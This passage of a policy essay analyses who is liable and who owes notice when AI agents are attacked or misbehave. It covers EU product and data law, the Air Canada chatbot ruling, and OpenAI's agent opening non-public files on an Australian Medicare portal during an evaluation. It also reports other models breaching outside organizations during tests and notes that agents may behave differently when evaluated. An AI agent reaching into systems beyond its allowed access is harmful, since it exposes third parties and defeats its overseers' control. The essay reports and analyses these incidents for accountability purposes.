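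If the software firm sells an assistant for the insurer to install on its own servers, the Act should apply. A look-up tool that opens any policyholder's file for anyone who writes in would be hard to reconcile with the Act's rule on access. If the firm hosts the same assistant as an online service, the Act probably does not apply, because it covers remote processing mainly where an installed product depends on that processing. A separate law, NIS2, sets security duties for cloud companies and managed service providers. The firm's duty to the insurer therefore depends partly on whose servers run the code, even though this makes no difference to the policyholder.

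Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Even if this rule covered Copilot, it would not have shortened the five months in which Microsoft knew of EchoLeak and its customers did not, because Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited the vulnerability.

The Act exempts people who publish open-source code without making a business of it. It creates the role of *steward* for foundations and other organizations that give sustained support to open-source projects meant for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but it does not have all of a manufacturer's duties and cannot be fined. A company that builds open-source code into a commercial product takes on the manufacturer's duties for the whole product.

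In the dispute over the Model Context Protocol, the foundation that now holds the protocol could well be a steward, in which case the Act would not oblige it to change the default in its kits. The makers of the affected applications would have to check what those kits do, so the legal position would be close to the maintainers' own view. It is also unclear whether model weights count as software. The Act defines software as computer code, and a file that holds only numbers may not qualify until somebody builds it into a program.

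### What the policyholder could claim

The policyholder would receive no money under any of the duties described so far. She could complain to an authority under the AI Act, but the Act gives her no right to compensation. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024) does give injured people a claim, and it covers software for the first time in plain terms, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. The claimant has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A court judging whether a product was defective can consider security requirements that bear on safety. Several of its rules favour the injured person in a security case:

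- A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after the sale while the product is under its control, including those caused by a missing security update.
- An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.
- If several companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from any one of them.
- A contract cannot exclude or limit the claim, so an "as is" clause has no effect on it.

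The maker of a defective component can also be liable. Free and open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt, but a company that puts it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that product.

This looks much like the 2023 rule with a right to damages added, but it covers only death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. If an attacker made an agent delete a family's photographs, the family could claim. The policyholder whose medical report went to a stranger could claim only if the disclosure made her ill, because a leak does not destroy or corrupt data.

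Her better claim is under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018 and covers the leak whether or not AI was involved. The insurer decides why and how to use her data, so it must keep the data secure and compensate her for any damage that a breach of the Regulation causes. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that fear of misuse after a leak can count as damage. A company escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. If the insurer and the software firm were both at fault, she can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share.

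Under the Regulation, the victim gets her money before the two companies settle how to divide the loss, which is the question the agencies left open. That is probably the right order. The division still matters to the companies, and at that stage the limits in their contracts matter again. If the insurer pays the victim and then pursues the software firm, a clause limiting the firm's liability may determine how much the insurer recovers.

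### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts have said little so far about who pays when an attacker misuses a company's AI system, but a Canadian ruling about a chatbot's mistake shows how a tribunal may treat the deploying organization. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site correctly stated that the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay him the difference.

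In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over inaccurate information its chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for this information, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

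The case supports the view that customers can hold a deploying organization to what its system tells them, whoever built the system. But it concerned a small claim, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. No supplier was a party, so the tribunal did not decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from one. The insurer's case also differs from Air Canada's because a criminal caused the disclosure and the policyholder had not relied on anything the assistant wrote.

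A court would therefore have to decide what care the insurer owed her. Her lawyer could cite the joint guidance, in which six agencies advise against giving agents sensitive work, as evidence of what counts as reasonable security.

### Whether the duties should be binding

Contracts cannot protect people who are not parties to them, such as the policyholder, who did not negotiate with the software firm or its API provider. Competition also discourages firms from spending on security. A software firm that spends $300,000 on a safer look-up tool has to recover the money from customers who cannot easily see the difference, while a rival can skip the work and charge less. A binding rule imposes the cost on both firms. Some suppliers have come to favour binding rules. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules on AI safety.

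Opponents can point out that nobody knows how to write some of these rules. No model resists every planted instruction in every setting, so a law that required this would ban useful products. A law that allowed some rate of successful attacks would have to rely on a test, and attackers can use methods the test doesn't cover. Regulators can check the Commission's one-third threshold, but it may not measure what they care about. The EU's postponement also disadvantaged companies that had prepared early for the original date. Liability could discourage model developers from publishing how often attacks succeed, because claimants could use those figures as evidence.

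The British government has kept its AI-specific measures voluntary and left the rest to existing regulators and general law. Teichmann describes this approach as pro-innovation and context-dependent. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 lists no bill on the most advanced models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

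In the United States, the 2023 strategy's proposal on software liability has not become federal law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on advanced AI, which the Associated Press described as a promise to police themselves through internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. California, by contrast, has required developers of the largest models to publish their safety measures since January 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Both laws address catastrophic harm, so they would not settle who pays for a leaked insurance file. An American policyholder would depend mostly on state negligence and data-breach laws for that.

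The objections to binding rules are much weaker for the ordinary software around a model than for the model's behaviour, because engineers have long known how to restrict access and keep logs. Britain has already made some security rules for internet-connected consumer devices compulsory. In 2018 the government published a voluntary code of 13 guidelines for manufacturers, and ETSI turned it into a European standard. Since April 2024, British law has required three of the guidelines: no universal default passwords, a public contact for reporting flaws, and a stated period of security updates. An inspector can check all three without predicting how a device will behave under attack. The AI Code has also been turned into an ETSI standard, but not into law. A requirement that an agent's tools check permissions at every request would be about as easy to inspect as the three device rules.

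## Duties that the guidance gives to nobody

A contract or a law can enforce a duty only after somebody has written it down and said who owes it. The joint guidance covers most of what went wrong in the insurer's case, but it does not say who is responsible for several other problems. One of them became public in September 2026, when Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website.

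### Harm to organizations outside the supply chain

In June 2026 OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had no part in the evaluation. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the portal holds no private data about individuals. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

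The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent opens the files |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, after a review of past training and evaluation runs |
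| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where Services Australia receives security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
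| 6 October | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologizes at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

OpenAI sent its email 29 days after its security team documented the incident, and the portal stayed online for another five days. For those 34 days, OpenAI knew of a weakness in a government system that an attacker could also have found.

In the nearest passage of the 2023 guidelines, which is about planning, the NCSC and its partners ask providers to understand the effects on "users, organisations, and wider society" if a component behaves unexpectedly. Services Australia is one of those organizations, but the duty to inform people of risks covers only "users further down the supply chain", which excludes Services Australia because it was not using OpenAI's agent. The agencies also want providers to publish bulletins about vulnerabilities when necessary, but this advice concerns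 reports that providers receive about their own systems.

The 2026 agent guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners has a similar limit. It does not tell an operator to contact an organization whose systems its agent has entered. It advises owners to understand a component's "possible external effects" before including it, and organizations to rehearse how to "detect, contain and recover from agent compromise". But the recovery it describes is the operator's own, and nobody had compromised OpenAI's agent.

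At the hearing, Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He also said that staff had thought of the incident as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That would explain why OpenAI used the inbox where a security researcher would report a website flaw. But OpenAI also had to report an intrusion by its own agent, which concerns an agency's lawyers and ministers as much as its programmers.

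OpenAI had some reason to check its facts, because a false alarm would have wasted the time of every organization it alerted. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that by October the company had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. But Services Australia needed little information to protect itself. Its staff began to validate the flaw on 14 September and confirmed it the next day. Kwon conceded that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", and he said OpenAI had alerted the government of New South Wales to a later incident within 48 hours.

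OpenAI may not have been obliged to notify anyone in June, August or September, even if it should have done so. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reported that OpenAI also said the industry lacks a clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour in training, evaluation or deployment.

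The duty would most sensibly fall on the company whose records show the intrusion. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, so the process cannot depend on the victim to start it. The company would also need a duty to examine its records, since OpenAI found the Medicare incident only in a review after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Such reviews can be expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data.

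An email in the released documents cites news reports that OpenAI would publicly report an incident within six business days if it was ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needed a minor investigation. If the longer limit had applied from 12 August, it would have expired on 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia.

Notice also has to reach somebody who will act on it. Services Australia initially rated the incident low-impact, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days. A duty to tell both the affected organization and the national cybersecurity agency would probably have removed most of that delay. Telling the public before the system is repaired, however, can help attackers. On 18 September the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. By then the portal had been offline for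 three days, which weakened this reason for secrecy.

Legal duties to report incidents would not necessarily help the victim. Fortune (2026), covering the hijacking of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents, notes that the EU's AI Act requires some developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Australia plans to require reports to the government. A developer could comply with either rule without telling the victim.

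The question is harder when several companies supply and run one agent. Suppose the insurer's assistant looks for a repair estimate online and opens a garage's private customer list. The API provider has the requests sent to the model, the software firm has a record of what the assistant's tools did, and the insurer has only the finished reply. Each could assume that another will tell the garage. The software firm should probably do it, because its records show which files the assistant opened, but under the 2023 guidelines its duty would end once it had warned the insurer.

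### Tests that a contractor runs

Developers hire outside firms to test their models, sometimes with safeguards switched off so the testers can see what a model can do. When the safeguards are off, the limits of the test environment are the main protection for everyone outside it.

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under test had entered other companies' systems. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta attributed its case to its partner's misconfiguration. OpenAI, which ran the Medicare evaluation internally, said instead that its models "took actions we did not intend".

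A faulty environment and an unintended action can both contribute to the same incident. Even if Meta's account of the cause is accurate, it does not settle whether Meta should have checked its partner's settings before the test. The company that suffered the intrusion also wants to know who was supposed to prevent it.

The guidance does not assign anyone the duty of confirming that a model cannot escape its environment when one company owns the model and another built the environment. The agencies recommend that developers train agents in "simulated, controlled environments" to prevent real harm, and test them in a sandbox before deployment. The 2023 guidelines call for access controls during both research and deployment, and for separating environments that hold sensitive code or data, but these controls mainly keep intruders away from the developer's assets.

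Some of the agencies' other advice makes that confirmation more important. They want evaluators to vary an agent's access to web search and code execution, probe for unexpected abilities, and regularly assess whether the agent can get around its safeguards. They also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, which gives testers a reason to make the environment realistic. A live internet connection is an easy way to do that, but it also makes it easy to involve people outside the test.

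A contractor hired to test a model does not fit the roles in the 2023 guidance well. It puts nothing on the market, so it is not a provider. It gives the model inputs and receives outputs, which makes it a user if the definition is read literally. The developer would then have to tell it about risks that the developer cannot mitigate, but the developer commissioned the test partly to find out what those risks are.

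This is a reason to keep the developer responsible for the boundary, even if the contractor builds it. The contractor knows its own machines and can configure the network, but the developer knows which safeguards are off, has seen how the model behaved in earlier tests, and can refuse to provide the model until the contractor shows that the environment is closed. A developer that uses ten contractors can also write one set of checks and require all ten to pass them, which takes less work than having each contractor write its own.

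If a model gets out of a contractor's machines and into another company's systems, the contractor may notice first. Its contract may forbid it to reveal anything about an unreleased model, and the developer may wait for the contractor's report before contacting anyone. The affected company can trace the activity only to the contractor's machines and may not know which developer is involved. A sensible rule would allow the contractor to warn that company immediately, despite any confidentiality clause, and would require the developer to supply the details.

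The agencies have begun to address testing. On 27 October the Australian Signals Directorate warned that new threats had emerged from "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing", according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. The US agencies' October practices also cover testing, but they are for model developers.

### Errors in a chain of agents

In their 2026 guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a group of agents that work together on a task such as approving payments. One agent plans, another retrieves information and a third makes the payment. If a payment is wrong, investigators may be unable to tell "which component or design choice caused the error", because each agent made only part of the decision and the logs are fragmented.

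The scenario has no further details, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the insurer uses three agents to pay repair bills, and a claims handler must approve any claim above $5,000. A garage sends a bill for $4,000 and then a corrected bill for $3,400. The retrieval agent returns both documents. The planning agent treats them as two jobs because nothing in the data marks the later bill as a replacement. The execution agent checks each bill against the limit and pays both. The insurer has paid $7,400 when it owed $3,400, and no person saw the claim.

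Each agent did roughly what its designer intended. The retrieval agent returned everything that matched, the planning agent made a plan for every bill it received, and the execution agent checked bills against the limit, although the limit applied to claims. If three different companies supplied the agents, each can show that its product worked.

Running the system again may not reproduce the mistake, because agents can act differently even when prompts appear identical, as the agencies point out. If the planning agent makes this mistake in 2% of runs, 20 repetitions have about a one-in-three chance of reproducing it at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰), and the investigators would need 149 for a 95% chance.

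The agencies advise organizations to "clearly assign responsibility and accountability for errors or adverse outcomes caused by the system", but they do not say to whom. The advice appears in the section on operating agents, which is mainly for vendors and operators, so each may think it is the other's job. If the insurer follows the advice on its own, it can make one of its managers responsible for recovering the $4,000 and preventing a repetition, but this does not oblige any of the three suppliers to help.

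Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate for governments, critical infrastructure and large enterprises is a little more specific. It calls for "a named executive" to be accountable for the risks to the organization from its use of AI. That executive would answer for the insurer's loss, but the wording does not cover harm to the garage, which might now be accused of billing twice.

The agent guidance contains most of what the investigators would need. The agencies recommend a unified audit log of everything that passes between agents, a record of each delegation, and Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method for finding causes in how a whole system works as well as in its separate parts. Investigators using CAST would probably find the cause in the example, which is that a limit set per claim was applied per bill. But the advice on unified logs is mostly for developers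 and vendors, and three vendors with separate products have no reason to build a common log unless a customer demands one.

Another recommendation could make tracing harder. The agencies suggest that several agents approve an action with moderate stakes before it goes ahead. A second planning agent might have caught the duplicate bill. If it had missed the bill, the insurer would have had one more approval to explain and one more supplier to question.

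One workable division would separate responsibility for losses from responsibility for making the agents' actions traceable. The organization that set the task and gave the agents its money should answer to outsiders such as the garage for the outcome, since it can stop the payments. The company that connected the agents should make their actions traceable, because only it decided what they pass to one another. If a software firm sold the insurer all three agents as one product, the software firm would be responsible for traceability. If the insurer bought and connected them separately, it would have both responsibilities.

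### Updates and retirements

An organization that tests an AI system learns how it behaves on the day of the test. The API provider may later change the model or stop offering it. The software firm's filters and the insurer's permissions stay the same, but nobody has tested them with the new model.

The 2023 guidelines come closest to covering this when they advise providers to "support users to evaluate and respond to model changes", for example through preview access and versioned interfaces. The NCSC and its partners do not say how long an old version should remain available, how much notice customers should get before the provider withdraws it, or whether the provider should keep fixing it until then. The provider also decides which updates are "major" and therefore count as new versions. A change that seems minor to the provider, such as a new way of reading attachments, could matter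 a lot to an insurer that receives claims as attachments.

The agencies tell providers to plan for decommissioning an AI system and to mitigate "risks to future similar systems", which concerns the provider's next product. They do not mention the customers who still depend on the old one.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend versioning and rollback so that, if an agent becomes unpredictable, an organization can return it to "known-good" behaviour. The software firm can keep every version of its own code, but it cannot restore the earlier behaviour if the API provider has retired the model that the older code used. The agencies do not make API providers responsible for keeping rollback possible.

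A notice period also gets shorter as it passes down the chain. Suppose the API provider announces a retirement 60 days ahead, and the software firm takes 45 days to adapt its assistant to the replacement and test it. That leaves the insurer 15 days. If the insurer needs 30 days to test the new version with its own records and permissions, it has to run the assistant untested for 15 days or answer the mail by hand. This can happen even if the API provider and the software firm each supported their users.

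Providers have good reasons not to keep every old model running. Each one costs money to host, and an older model may resist planted instructions less well than its successor. A quick change can also be safer when attackers are already using a flaw. The Australian Signals Directorate advises boards to accept more short outages, and even the occasional bad patch, so that staff can repair internet-facing services faster. That advice suits software with a known vulnerability, but replacing a model gives the customer new behaviour along with any correction, and some of that behaviour may be worse.

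A useful duty would treat urgent security corrections and ordinary model retirements separately. For an urgent correction, the API provider could change the model at once and tell customers what it changed and why. For a retirement, it could give enough notice for two rounds of testing, one by the company that built the application and another by the organization that runs it. The company that built the application would have to pass on the announcement immediately, without waiting to finish its own tests.

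### Organizations too small to assess or negotiate

The insurer in these examples has 400,000 policyholders and presumably some technical staff. An insurance broker with 12 employees might pay $3,000 a year for the same claims assistant. It would have no security team, and the person who chose the product would also run the office.

The 2023 guidelines tell a provider to follow its "existing risk management policies" if a supplier falls short of the provider's security standards. This advice would apply to the broker if it offered the assistant under its own name, but the broker may have no written standards or policies.

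The broker would find the agent guidance no easier to carry out. Its section on monitoring alone recommends 14 practices, including several independent monitoring systems that check an agent's reports against one another. The broker could follow the advice to limit agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, because that requires restraint more than expertise. It could also keep a person in charge of every reply. Most of the other recommendations require staff the broker does not have.

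The Medicare case suggests that small organizations can be at a disadvantage as victims of other companies' agents, as well as when they buy their own. Services Australia missed OpenAI's email for a day and a half and needed another four days to confirm the flaw, even though it has a security operations centre staffed around the clock, people who test its systems for weaknesses, and help from the national signals agency. A broker, with far fewer resources, might have taken the email for spam.

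The broker could pay a consultant to test the assistant, but if a competent test costs $30,000, it costs as much as ten years' subscription. If 200 brokers shared one test, each would pay $150. The product is largely the same for all of them, so most of the results would apply to every broker, although each would still need to check its own permissions. The agencies encourage security practitioners and researchers to "share evaluation findings", but they do not suggest who should commission tests for small buyers. A trade association or a public agency could do it. The supplier could also pay an independent tester and give the results to every customer, provided that it did not choose which results to publish.

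The supplier could be responsible for defaults that the broker cannot set itself, such as human approval and access to one file at a time, but the broker would still have to check its own records. If an employee has stored scanned passports in the folder for repair photographs, somebody at the broker has to find them. A single page of instructions for a reader with no technical training would help that person more than another list of controls.

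### Leaving it to contract

The agencies could reply that general guidance should leave such details to the companies concerned. No single notice period suits both a parking-permit chatbot and a system that predicts generator failures. The companies know their products, so they can agree on terms that fit them and change those terms when the contract is renewed. The guidance takes much longer to change because several countries have to approve it.

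This reply is convincing for most of what a developer and a testing contractor owe each other. Both are usually technical companies that already sign a contract before the test, and they can use it to specify who checks the network, who watches the run and who pays if something goes wrong. The reply is also fairly convincing for updates when the buyer is large. A bank that spends millions on a model can ask for a year's notice before the model is retired and will often get it.

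How easily an organization can assign these duties by contract depends on who assembled the chain of agents. If it buys all its agents from one integrator, it can require that integrator to keep a complete log and explain errors. If it connects agents from three vendors itself, it has a contract with each vendor, but the vendors may have none with one another. The organization would then have to write matching terms on logs and cooperation into all three contracts and get every vendor to accept them. A large insurer might manage this. Guidance that supplied standard wording would make it easier, and the parties could still decide who takes on each duty.

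Telling the parties to settle the matter by contract does not work for organizations outside the supply chain. Services Australia could not have negotiated with OpenAI over an agent it did not know existed. When a developer and its contractor run a test that enters another company's systems, that company gets no notice from the contract between them. Nor does the advice work for the broker, which must accept the supplier's standard terms or do without the product, so the supplier settles the matter alone.

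The agencies could still respect contracts by recommending defaults that companies are free to change, such as 90 days' notice before a model is retired. The bank could negotiate for a year. If the broker's supplier offered 30 days, the broker could point to the published figure, and the supplier would have to explain why it was giving less.
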